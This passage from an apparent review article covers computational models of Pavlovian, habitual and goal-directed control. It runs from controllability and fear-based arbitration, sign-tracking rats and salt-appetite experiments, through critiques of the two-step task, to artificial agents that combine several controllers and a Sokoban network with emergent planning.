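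Swart, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Frontal network dynamics reflect neurocomputational mechanisms for reducing maladaptive biases* that frontal control could strengthen the instrumental controller, weaken the Pavlovian one, or both. The 2006 model can't distinguish these, because lowering ω always does both. In the 2012 model, π can fall while the learned values of the responses stay the same. *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* (2026) extends the work on theta to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and links their difficulties to poorer coordination between frontal and motor rhythms.

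### When outcomes seem uncontrollable

Dorfman and Gershman offer a reason for the Pavlovian weight to change. They treat the two controllers as rival predictors of reward. The Pavlovian predictor learns a single chance of reward for each picture, while the instrumental predictor learns a separate chance for each response to the picture. The instrumental predictor can therefore represent everything the Pavlovian one can, and more, but each of its estimates is based on less experience.

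That extra detail is a drawback when actions don't matter. Suppose a picture brings reward half the time whatever a person does. After a few lucky presses, the instrumental predictor will predict more reward for pressing than for waiting, although the difference is due to chance. The Pavlovian predictor avoids this error because it pools all the trials. Bayesian inference takes this into account automatically, because a more flexible predictor spreads its probability over more possible results and so assigns less to each one.

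The balance of evidence is L, the logarithm of the odds that outcomes are uncontrollable. If θₛ is the Pavlovian estimate of the chance of reward and θₛₐ is the instrumental estimate for the response just made, L changes after each trial:

- after a reward, L ← L + log(θₛ / θₛₐ)
- after no reward, L ← L + log((1 − θₛ) / (1 − θₛₐ))

The Pavlovian weight is then w = 1/(1 + exp(−L)). Suppose L = 0, so w = 0.5, and the Pavlovian predictor gives a 50 percent chance of reward while the instrumental predictor gives 75 percent. A reward lowers w to 0.40, and no reward raises it to 0.67. Over many trials, w tends to fall if rewards come 75 percent of the time and to rise if they come half the time. Like the rules for arbitration between habit and planning, this rule favors whichever controller has predicted better.

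To test the theory, Dorfman and Gershman ran two online experiments with rewards but no punishments. For one picture, pressing the space bar earned a reward 75 percent of the time, and for another, not pressing did. A third picture set the level of control. In the high-control condition, pressing for it was rewarded 80 percent of the time, while in the low-control condition, pressing and not pressing were each rewarded 50 percent of the time. They measured the bias as the difference in accuracy between the first two pictures, whose rules were the same in both conditions.

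The bias was larger in the low-control condition in both experiments, but the effects were small. In the first experiment, which put each of 185 people in one condition or the other, the difference was 0.31 standard deviations. In the second, 129 people experienced both conditions, and the difference was 0.18. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the low-control group in the first experiment would have a larger bias than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 59 percent of the time, and about 57 percent of people in the second would have a larger bias under low control. Both results only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers had excluded about 30 percent of recruits for poor accuracy.

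The low-control picture also came with less reward, and that reward was less predictable, so control may not be what mattered. An experiment with people could make a better comparison by using the design of a simulation in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*. The simulation had two warning signals with the same chance of shock under the best response. The choice of response affected the chance of shock for only one signal, and the simulated Pavlovian influence was stronger for the other.

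Later results give the theory partial support. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making* compared people who had more or less control over their outcomes. Its prespecified measure showed no difference in bias, but the Pavlovian parameter in a fitted model changed in the expected direction. Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021), in *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, connected controllability to the earlier work on theta. Theta tracked the model's estimate of how controllable outcomes seemed to each person, and it was weaker when the Pavlovian weight was higher.

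The theory has more difficulty explaining the pigeons' behavior. On an omission schedule, pecking determines whether food comes, so outcomes are highly controllable. With enough trials, the instrumental predictor should come to control behavior and the pecking should stop, yet some of Williams and Williams's birds continued for more than 1,000 trials. Dorfman and Gershman list this behavior as something their model does not yet explain. Controllability may adjust the Pavlovian weight but be unable to reduce it to zero.

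### Fear as a safeguard

A bias that costs people money in the laboratory may still be useful elsewhere. Learning which actions are dangerous by trying them can be fatal, and an innate response is available before the first mistake. Dayan and Seymour therefore describe Pavlovian responses as a ready-made, evolved alternative to flexible but risky learning.

Mahajan, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, asked whether a separate fear system also helps an animal that is still learning. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar berry ten times. Nine meals are worth 1 each, and one makes it ill and is worth −5. A learner that combines gains and losses will value the berry at about 0.4 and keep eating, which is risky if the next illness could kill it. A separate fear memory retains the illness even after later good meals.

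But an animal so fearful that it avoids everything suspicious never discovers what is safe. Mahajan and colleagues let the weight ω vary with associability, a measure of how surprising recent outcomes have been. When outcomes are surprising, fear has more influence. As they become predictable, ω falls and the learner relies more on what it has learned about its actions. In simulations, this made learning both safe and efficient. The model also captured people's choices and reaction times in a simple approach–withdrawal experiment.

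This rule resembles Dorfman and Gershman's, but it measures uncertainty directly instead of comparing two predictors. Mahajan and colleagues report that their weight is steadier and also works in larger simulated environments, whereas Dorfman and Gershman's can fluctuate even when controllability stays the same. But associability does not distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. Shocks that come at random will always be surprising, so fear could remain influential even after a person has learned the odds exactly.

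### Is the bias a stable trait?

Researchers have used the go/no-go task to study psychiatric conditions and have reported, for example, larger biases after trauma and smaller ones in depression. In making such comparisons, they assume that the task measures a stable trait. To check this, researchers give the task to the same people twice and correlate their scores. By convention, a correlation of at least 0.7 is acceptable.

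The standard task has low test-retest reliability. Saeedpour and colleagues called individual differences "consistent" in their title, but they found a correlation over two weeks of 0.40 when they calculated the bias from accuracy, and only 0.25 when they estimated it with a learning model. At 0.25, a person's first score accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the second. Michael Moutoussis and colleagues had earlier retested adolescents and young adults after 6 or 18 months and found a correlation of only about 0.1 for the model's bias parameter.

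Practice may be part of the problem. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a game about deciding whether to repair robots. The 103 participants repeated it up to three times over four weeks. Accuracy was 85 percent in the first session and nearly perfect afterward, and the bias fell by half or more. Some participants had apparently worked out that each set of robots contained one of every type. Once they knew which of the two winning robots needed repair, they could infer that the other did not. Correlations between sessions were 0.40 for the bias toward pressing to win and 0.47 for the bias when people could lose.

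In a second experiment with 110 people, Zorowitz and colleagues used 24 robots instead of 8. Each robot appeared only 8 to 12 times, and not every set contained all four types, so people could no longer work out the answers by elimination. They improved much less with practice and showed a larger Pavlovian bias. The correlations for the model's parameters now ranged from 0.70 to 0.99.

These correlations are not directly comparable with Saeedpour and colleagues' results, because Zorowitz and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates all of a person's sessions together. But they used the same method in their first experiment, so the improvement in the second is good evidence that the original task was part of the problem. The second experiment lasted only two weeks, too short to show that the bias is stable over months or years.

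The low reliability of the standard task also affects how to interpret the earlier psychiatric findings. If the reliability is 0.25 and a symptom has a true correlation of 0.4 with Pavlovian bias, researchers should expect to observe only about 0.2, even if they measure the symptom perfectly. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes about four times as many participants as detecting one of 0.4. A small study that finds no relationship is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and one that reports a strong relationship needs replication, preferably with the improved task.

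## From 2011: doubts about how many controllers there are

In the 2006 model, the Pavlovian controller stores one value for each signal and responds to a signal of food only by approaching it. Both assumptions now look too simple. Rats differ in what they approach when food is due, and in one experiment they were drawn to a signal whose stored value must have been strongly negative. Other work has cast doubt on the idea that habits are model-free.

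### Rats that go to the lever and rats that go to the tray

Suppose a lever slides into a cage for eight seconds and a pellet then drops into a tray some distance away. Some rats run to the lever and handle it until it retracts, while others go straight to the tray and wait. Psychologists call the first response sign-tracking and the second goal-tracking. Neither response affects whether the pellet arrives.

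Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, used this difference to study dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. According to a popular theory, bursts of dopamine signal the prediction error. If so, as a rat learns, the burst in response to the pellet should shrink, because the pellet is no longer a surprise, and the burst in response to the lever should grow.

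The researchers used two lines of rats, bred over 20 generations for high or low activity in an unfamiliar place. The active line consistently became sign-trackers and the inactive line goal-trackers, and both learned equally fast. In a later test without food, a rat could make the lever appear briefly by poking its nose into a hole. Both lines did this, but the lever was a stronger reward for the sign-trackers.

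Flagel and colleagues then measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, in five rats from each line. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew over six sessions and the response to the pellet shrank, as the theory predicts. In the goal-trackers, the pellet kept triggering dopamine release throughout, even though these rats had learned just as well that the lever meant food. Ordinary rats from neither line showed the same two patterns.

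Other rats trained for seven sessions on flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The drug also suppresses behavior directly, so the test of what they had learned was an eighth session without it. The rats bred for sign-tracking still did not approach the lever. The goal-trackers went to the tray as readily as rats that had never received the drug. Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine serves the kind of learning that makes a cue attractive in itself, and is not a universal teaching signal.

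Later work has narrowed this conclusion. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a click to produce goal-tracking. Blocking D1 dopamine receptors impaired the learning of both responses, while blocking D2 receptors impaired only the learning of sign-tracking. Goal-tracking therefore seems to need some dopamine. But recordings of single neurons still show a difference between the two kinds of rat. In *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* (2019), accumbens neurons responded less and less to the reward in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers, beginning in the first session. A 2026 review, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, still cites this difference as evidence against the view that dopamine carries only a prediction error.

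The two responses may also differ in what the rat has learned about the food. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports the result stated in its title, which would be expected if sign-tracking relied on a stored value and goal-tracking on knowledge of the particular food. However, *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* (2019) notes that a more recent experiment has contested this result.

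This variety affects how to interpret an omission experiment. A pigeon that waited at the feeder instead of pecking the key would lose no food, however strong its Pavlovian control, because only pecks cancel the food. If the rule instead cancels food whenever a rat enters the tray, a goal-tracker loses food while a sign-tracker still gets it. The amount of food an animal loses therefore depends on where its innate response takes it as well as on the Pavlovian weight ω.

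### A repellent lever that became attractive overnight

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three levers. One lever came out just before a tube squirted salt solution, about three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came out before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and ignored the third. When the salt lever appeared they turned away, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

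After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the levers came out again, at first without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever on its first appearance and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change.

When the strong salt solution followed the lever again, the rats licked as they do for pleasant tastes, but the lever became no more attractive. The lever lost much of its appeal once the rats' sodium had returned to normal, although they had not tasted the solution since then.

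A stored value can't explain why the rats approached the lever. If salt is worth −1 to a rat with normal sodium, 50 pairings will bring the lever's value v very close to −1. The prediction-error rule changes v only after another outcome, and the rats approached before they received salt again. If bodily need multiplied the stored value, as hunger might multiply the value of grain, v would become more negative and the lever more repellent.

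Adding something to the stored value works better. Robinson and Berridge describe their result with a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which in simplified form is

current pull of the signal = learned value + log κ

The factor κ represents the state of the brain and body. It is 1 in the state the rat was trained in, so its logarithm adds nothing. If sodium shortage raised κ to 10, the pull of the salt lever would be −1 + 2.3 = 1.3. But if the shortage added 2.3 to every signal, the pull of the sugar lever and the third lever would have risen just as much, and it didn't rise at all. The rat must know which lever goes with salt, and v doesn't contain that information.

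Even a planner could fail here. It might know that the lever brings salt, look up what salt had been worth in the past, and get −1. To produce the observed behavior, the rat has to predict the taste and then evaluate it according to its present need:

value of the lever = chance of salt × worth of salt to the body now

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, concluded that Pavlovian prediction can be model-based. Theorists had usually assumed that it was model-free, as it is in the 2006 model. Besides the evidence from salt, two other findings show that animals learn which food to expect. If a tone has signaled a food and an experimenter then pairs the tone with illness, the animal can develop an aversion to the food, even though the food was absent during that pairing. In blocking, a signal that already predicts food normally prevents an animal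 from learning about a second signal presented with it, but this effect weakens when the food changes to a different one of equal value.

They don't claim that all Pavlovian prediction works this way. If a signal has only come before another signal, never directly before food, an animal's response to it is less affected when the food loses its value, as expected of a response tied to a stored value.

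The salt rats' behavior was otherwise as inflexible as the 2006 model implies. They nibbled the lever even though it wasn't salty and nibbling it had never produced salt. A sophisticated prediction triggered a fixed response, so the distinction between model-free and model-based learning is separate from the one between Pavlovian and instrumental control. Crossing the two gives four combinations, where earlier theory had three controllers.

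Robinson and Berridge also suggest why their rats did not need to taste the salt again, when rats in some lever-press experiments had to re-taste a food before its new value affected their pressing. They think a distinctive Pavlovian signal was crucial. They apply the same explanation to an older result, in which rats that lacked salt pressed more on a lever that had earned salty water. That lever was itself a signal of salt, so its attraction may have caused the extra pressing that researchers had attributed to planning.

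The main reservation is that salt may be a special case. Wild animals often run short of sodium, and evolution may have prepared them to seek anything linked to its taste. It is hard to run the same test with ordinary food because, as Dayan and Berridge point out, every rat has already eaten both while hungry and while nearly full. Dopamine's role is also unclear. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that a marker of neural activity in the nucleus accumbens rose most when rats short of sodium were shown the salt lever. Yet *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors there did not change rats' appetite for salt. The two results are compatible, since wanting salt and being drawn to a signal of salt may depend on different processes.

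### What the two-step task measures

The other doubt concerns habits. Much of the evidence that people combine model-free and model-based learning comes from the two-step task, where wins after a rare route separate the two. In the version with spaceships and planets, a planner values the ships as

ship A = 0.7 × planet X + 0.3 × planet Y

ship B = 0.3 × planet X + 0.7 × planet Y

Suppose a person picks ship A, lands on planet Y by the rare route and wins, which raises the value of Y by 0.1. A planner then raises the value of ship A by 0.03 and ship B by 0.07, so its preference shifts toward B, the ship the person didn't take. A model-free learner credits ship A with the win.

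| Last trial | Model-free learner's next first choice | Planner's next first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, win | Repeats more | Repeats more |
| Usual route, no win | Repeats less | Repeats less |
| Rare route, win | Repeats more | Repeats less |
| Rare route, no win | Repeats less | Repeats more |

Daw and colleagues published the original experiment in 2011. In it, 17 people each made about 200 first choices, between Tibetan characters instead of spaceships. As a group they showed both patterns. When the researchers fitted a model that blends the two sets of values, the median weight was 61 percent model-free and 39 percent model-based.

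A planner with the wrong idea of the task can produce the same data. Suppose a person plans but dismisses rare trips as flukes and learns little from them. After a usual trip, this person repeats the first choice 20 percentage points more often than normal following a win and 20 points less often following a loss. After a rare trip, the effects reverse and shrink to 5 points. If both kinds of trip count equally, the person repeats the choice 7.5 points more often than normal after wins and 7.5 points less often after losses. An analyst would mistake this pattern for model-free learning.

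Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argued from new experiments, simulations and a reanalysis of published data that this happens in practice. With more detailed instructions, people made mostly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) described two early versions of the task, with 21 and 24 participants, in the poster *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* These versions used stories about a magic carpet and a spaceship to explain the rare trips. In a blog post with nearly the same title, the researchers report ample evidence that people often misunderstand the standard task.

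Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that the opposite mistake is also possible, because small changes to the task's design can make a purely model-free learner produce the pattern that researchers take as a sign of planning. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found that people's mouse movements could reveal that they knew a task's structure even when they did not use that knowledge to choose.

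This is a strong criticism of the 61 percent figure and of studies that compare such figures between groups. For instance, Kool and colleagues report that children show almost no planning in the task. This could be because children plan less or because they understand the instructions less well.

The case that people have no model-free learning is weaker. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) gave people a variant of the task before and after explaining its structure. At first, their choices were mostly model-free, and only a minority learned to plan from experience alone. The explanation then greatly increased planning. People who have been told how the task works may have little use for stored values, but this may not apply to rats in a lever-press experiment, which get no instructions.

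### Failed attempts to train habits in people

If extensive practice turns plans into habits, training people for longer should produce habits. Until 2018, only one published experiment had shown this. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, over one day or three, and then let each person eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the test that followed, people trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days did not.

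de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to show an effect of longer training and failed each time. In their first experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent a mild shock to one wrist or the other. One group had 2 trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that side. Another experiment used a loud noise instead of shocks, and a third tested whether people could withhold practiced responses once the reward had become worthless. The last two repeated Tricomi's experiment.

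Thirty-three trials is far less practice than the hundreds of rewarded presses in the rat experiments, so the shock result alone would be weak evidence. The two repetitions of Tricomi's experiment are more damaging. Given the size of the original effect, 16 people should have been enough to detect it, and de Wit and colleagues tested at least 24 per group.

They also argued that if the amount of training doesn't affect the results of these tests, weak goal-directed control is the more likely reason that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding after devaluation. Some researchers had attributed this to habits that form too easily.

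*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reported success with a smartphone game that let people respond whenever they liked during daily life. Those with longer training were less sensitive to devaluation. But the people who engaged most with the app were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they got more practice and more rewards. As with Garr and colleagues' rats, repetition alone doesn't seem to determine whether behavior becomes habitual.

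The same study tested whether habits are the product of model-free learning. Model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behavior rather than habits, and model-based learning was associated with neither. By contrast, Claire Gillan and colleagues had reported in 2015 that people who planned more in the two-step task were also more sensitive to devaluation. The newer finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. Still, if habits were simply model-free learning in control of behavior, the two measures should agree much better than this.

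### What else a habit could be

Model-free learning also has trouble explaining behavior under omission schedules. An action's stored value should soon fall once the action prevents or delays reward, yet extensively trained rats kept pressing a lever when pressing delayed their reward. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine made this failure central to their criticism of the model-free account in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* (2012).

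One proposal is that a habit is a sequence of actions that practice has joined into a unit. A planner chooses the whole sequence, much as a driver decides to change gear, and the individual movements follow without further evaluation. In the two-step task, someone who wins after choosing "left, then right" may choose the same sequence again. This repeats the first choice after a win, whether the transition to the planet was common or rare, and so looks model-free. But the proposal also predicts that the person will sometimes press right again after landing on the other planet, where pressing right selects a different alien.

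*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) describes two experiments designed to separate the two explanations. It reports evidence that people both use action sequences and learn in a model-free way. If that is right, sequences explain only some of the apparent model-free influence in the two-step task.

In *Habits without Values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig removed reward from habits altogether. In their model, each response has a habit strength H, which rises whenever the animal makes the response and falls when it makes another:

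- for the response just made, H ← H + α(1 − H)
- for every other response, H ← H − αH

With α = 0.1, a response's habit strength rises from 0 to 0.65 after ten repetitions in a row and to 0.99 after fifty, whether or not any of them was rewarded. Reward matters only at the beginning, when it leads the goal-directed controller to choose the response repeatedly. To test this, an experimenter could make a rat press two levers equally often, one for large pellets and one for small. A model-free learner would store a higher value for the first lever, but on Miller and colleagues' account, the two habits should be equally strong.

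Their theory complicates the use of omission schedules to identify Pavlovian control. The test assumes that a habit will adapt once the response stops producing food. If habits contain no values, losing food doesn't weaken them, and each further response makes them stronger. An animal could then go on losing food out of habit until goal-directed control intervened. This may have happened to some of the pigeons that had first got grain by pecking. But repetition can't explain why a bird starts to peck when pecking has only ever canceled its food, or why chicks that had never pecked for food touched a key that signaled it, so Pavlovian control is still needed to explain those cases.

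The successor representation is a compromise between planning and stored values. The learner stores, for each situation s, how much time it can expect to spend in every later situation s′, with the distant future counting less. Call this M(s, s′). The value of a situation is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in s′ and the sum runs over all later situations. Suppose the red door leads through a hall to a room with $10, and the blue door leads through another hall to a room with $1. If a person learns that the amounts have been swapped, R changes and the blue door immediately looks better. Suppose instead that the person starts in each hall and finds that the two halls now lead to each other's rooms. The stored prediction for the red door still points to the $10 room, so the person will keep choosing red until they have gone through the doors again. A full planner would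 adjust in both cases, and a model-free learner in neither.

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found this difference in two experiments with people, who adapted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences of events. The researchers suggest that the difference reveals a more cognitive kind of habit. Devaluation tests wouldn't detect this kind of habit, though, because a rat using a successor representation would stop pressing as soon as the pellet lost its value.

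In the two-step task, the routes stay the same and only the rewards change, so a learner that stores predicted future situations (a successor representation) would look like a planner. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* uses this to simulate behavior in the task by combining such a learner with a model-free one.

Dayan and Berridge suggested another reason why an animal might ignore devaluation, which they call defocusing. With long training, its prediction of the outcome may lose detail, so that a rat pressing a lever expects "something tasty" instead of a particular pellet. Illness then lowers the value of the pellet but not of "something tasty", so the rat keeps pressing. Researchers who use devaluation to identify habits would classify this pressing as a habit, although it depends on a model-based prediction.

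| What the animal has stored | Devaluation, tested without reward | Prediction that could set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each action (model-free learning) | Keeps responding | Larger rewards in training leave a higher stored value |
| How often it has made each response | Keeps responding | Equal repetition makes equally strong habits, whatever the reward |
| A sequence of actions | May not start the sequence, but finishes it once started | The second action follows even when the first has an unexpected result |
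| Predicted future situations | Stops at once | It adapts faster to changed rewards than to changed routes |
| A vague prediction of the outcome | Keeps responding | It stops when a whole class of rewards loses its appeal, as when a hungry animal is made thirsty instead |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. All of them are consistent with the observation that practice can make behavior less sensitive to its outcome, so that observation, which began the study of habits in rats, can't be used to choose between them.

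### Whether to keep counting controllers

In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (2020), Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argued that the search for two systems had become an obstacle. They accepted that model-free and model-based algorithms differ and that the contrast had led to good experiments, but they objected to using it to describe how the mind is organized.

One reason for doubt is that neither model-free learning nor planning is a single process. Before a brain can store the value of an action, it has to determine what counts as a situation or an action. This takes attention and memory, which planning also needs. Another reason is that psychologists tend to treat several distinctions as one. Habitual behavior, automatic behavior and model-free learning often go together, but a person can plan without effort or follow a simple rule with great concentration.

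The contrast also affects what researchers can find, because an analysis that fits choices with a single weight between two learners assigns everything a person does to one or the other. If someone wins after choosing the left-hand picture, remembers this clearly and chooses it again, they are using short-term memory, but the analysis will probably classify the choice as model-free. De Wit and colleagues describe a similar limitation in devaluation tests, where strong habits and weak planning produce the same score.

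The best evidence for keeping at least two instrumental controllers is still that damage to two regions of the striatum has opposite effects in rats. This result doesn't depend on the two-step task or on any theory of what each region computes, so it would hold even if habits turned out to be action sequences or mere repetition. But it can't show that one region contains a model-based learner and the other a model-free one.

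Researchers who study people have mostly kept the distinction and tried to improve the measurements. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage task to test whether people can learn which strategy suits their environment, and concluded that the environment's demands guide how much people plan. The original task also remains in use. *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* (2025) draws on five samples of people who completed versions of it, and treats their choices as a measure of planning. This is reasonable if the participants understood the task, but Feher da Silva and Hare's results mean that researchers need to check whether they did.

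## From 2018: artificial agents with several controllers

Engineers decide how many controllers an artificial agent has, whereas the number in a rat has to be inferred. Some engineers have recently built agents with separate Pavlovian, habitual or planning parts. These agents show what follows from a particular way of combining controllers. They are not evidence that controllers form or conflict by themselves, because the designers built in both the controllers and the rule that settles disagreements. An agent that developed more than one way of choosing after a single kind of training would be better evidence.

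### A search team with Pavlovian cues

Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) write in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* that engineers have relied almost exclusively on instrumental learning. The same group then combined Pavlovian, model-free and model-based parts in one agent and tested it in simulation (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026, *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*). Four agents, which could represent drones, search a 24-by-36-square floor plan for a radio beacon. They succeed when their combined measurements can locate it to within half a meter.

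Two kinds of place serve as cues. A door or window, which the researchers call a gate, often leads to a clear line of sight to the beacon. A region without GPS makes an agent unsure of its position, which makes its measurements unreliable. An agent earns 8 points for entering a gate from a place without a line of sight, loses 8 for entering a region without GPS, and earns 100 when the team locates the beacon. Shan and colleagues set the cue rewards by hand and assumed that the agents already knew what each cue predicted.

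At each step, an agent gives every possible move a score:

score = P · (model-based value) + (1 − P) · (model-free value) + β · (Pavlovian push)

P, the weight on planning, depends on how reliable each learner has been. A learner's reliability is n₀(n + 1)/(n − n₀), where n is its number of predictions and n₀ is the number that were about right. If the planner has been right 8 times out of 10 and the model-free learner 5 times out of 10, their reliabilities are 44 and 11. P is the planner's share of the total, 44/55, or 0.8.

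The Pavlovian push is positive for a move into a gate, negative for a move into a region without GPS, and zero for any other move. Its size equals the learned value of the agent's current position. Unlike the Pavlovian weight ω in the 2006 model, β does not reduce the instrumental part. β stays at 1 throughout, whereas Mahajan and colleagues' fear safeguard loses influence as outcomes become predictable.

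Under this rule, the push can override the agent's learned values. Suppose an agent's position has a value of 40, a shortcut through a region without GPS has a learned value of 45, and a detour has a learned value of 38. The push lowers the shortcut's score to 5, so the agent takes the detour. The push grows with the reward the agent expects, much as each grain of food strengthened the simulated pigeon's urge to peck.

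Shan and colleagues compared the full agent with three reduced versions: model-free learning alone, model-free learning with the Pavlovian push, and model-free learning with planning. They averaged the results over 40 simulations. The full agent was the first to settle on an efficient way of searching, after about 200 of its 1,200 practice missions. It also stayed well away from the region without GPS, whereas agents with planning but no push skirted its edge.

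The push also changed the balance between the model-free learner and planning. The weight on planning rose and stayed high without the push, but settled at a lower level with it. Shan and colleagues explain that the push kept agents out of places where rewards were hard to predict, so the model-free learner made fewer errors and planning had less of an advantage.

Faster learning is unsurprising in an agent that starts with correct hints. The beacon and the starting positions were fixed, and the cues on this floor plan pointed the right way. A harder test would include a gate that leads away from the beacon, or a beacon that agents could reach only by crossing a region without GPS. In either case, the push could slow the agents down or even make them fail.

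### Habits for a virtual person

In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to create virtual people who behave believably at home. They thought earlier virtual people seemed unnatural because all their actions served a goal, so their system, GEMS, adds habits that can interrupt the current task.

Bao and colleagues collected 571 pairs of cues and habitual actions, such as drinking when a glass of water is in view, from questionnaires, psychological studies and datasets. For each character, a language model picks 30 suitable pairs and gives each pair a strength H between 0 and 1. When the current situation resembles a stored cue closely enough, the habit becomes a candidate for action. The characters never gain or lose habits through practice. Some of the stored actions, such as touching oneself when anxious, might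 be closer to innate responses than to habits.

For the goal-directed part, a language model proposes three actions, predicts what each would lead to, and rates how well the result would serve the goal. It rates the habitual action in the same way. With the rating rescaled to a value Q between 0 and 1, each action gets the score

U = wG · Q + wH · H

and the character performs the action with the highest score. The two weights add up to 1. The goal-directed weight is wG = ρ(1 − F), where ρ is the character's usual preference for goal-directed control and F is the interference from stress, depletion (reduced self-control) and mental load.

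GEMS rates each of these three states from 0 to 10. The chance of interference rises with the rating, from about 16 percent at a rating of 3 to about 63 percent at 7. When interference occurs, F is about 0.71 for stress, 0.60 for depletion and 0.63 for mental load. If several states interfere at once, only the largest F counts. Bao and colleagues based these values on experiments with people. In one, the model-based share of control fell from 0.45 to 0.27 when people had a second task.

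Suppose a character with ρ = 0.5 is cleaning the house. Wiping the table serves the goal well and isn't a habit. Sitting on the sofa does little for the goal but is a moderately strong habit. Without interference, the goal-directed and habit weights are both 0.5. If depletion interferes, the goal-directed weight falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the habit weight rises to 0.8.

| Invented example | Q | H | U without interference | U with depletion |
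|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the table | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Sit on the sofa | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The character wipes the table in one case and sits down in the other, although its goal and habit are the same in both. With these weights, a perfect plan with no habit supporting it scores 0.2, so any habit stronger than 0.25 outscores it.

Bao and colleagues asked 94 people to choose the more human-like of two behaviors, without telling them where either came from. Among the 53 who read descriptions, 66 percent preferred GEMS to a version without habits, as did 68 percent of the 41 who watched animations. When the alternative was real human behavior, 43 percent chose GEMS from descriptions and 46 percent from animations. Adding habits seems to help, but the groups were too small to show that GEMS is as convincing as a real person. With 53 judgments, a result of 43 percent is compatible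 with a true preference of about 30 to 57 percent.

Most of the other scores come from a language model, which rated naturalness, coherence and fit with the character's personality out of 100. GEMS averaged 88, and the best earlier system averaged about 72. Behavior that is too regular lowers the naturalness score, which favors GEMS because it is designed to interrupt itself. Still, the language model ranked GEMS and three earlier systems in the same order as the people who read descriptions.

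Tests that removed parts of GEMS showed that habits raised the naturalness score and that the rule for choosing between habits and plans raised all three scores. Giving one of the earlier systems the same habits and GEMS's animation software improved its average by only about two points.

The timing of habits also seems to matter. When mental load started high and could interfere with planning, 56 percent of actions were habitual and the average score was 88. When Bao and colleagues set ρ to 0.05, so that habit always dominated, the share of habitual actions was almost the same, but the average score was 77.

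These results concern how human the behavior looks. They don't test whether people have two controllers or combine them by a weighted sum. A character in GEMS stops cleaning under strain because its designers gave strain that effect.

### Planning learned by model-free training

Training can produce a way of choosing that nobody programmed. In an early example, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues used model-free learning to train a recurrent network, whose activity carries information from one step to the next. They trained it on many variations of a task and then froze its connections. The network could still adapt to new rewards through changes in its activity. In the two-step task, its choices followed the pattern expected of a planner, although its training was model-free.

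That evidence came from choices, which Feher da Silva and Hare showed can be misleading in the two-step task. Researchers can also look inside an artificial network, and two groups have since done so with one that plays Sokoban.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play the game by model-free learning, and it played very well. The network had no separate model of the game and no search procedure, yet it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, as a planner would.

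Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves in the network's activity. For every square of the board, they used a linear probe to predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. A linear probe is a simple classifier that can detect information only if the network represents it fairly directly. The probes predicted the pushes far better from the network's activity than from the picture of the board, so the network had already computed much of what it would do.

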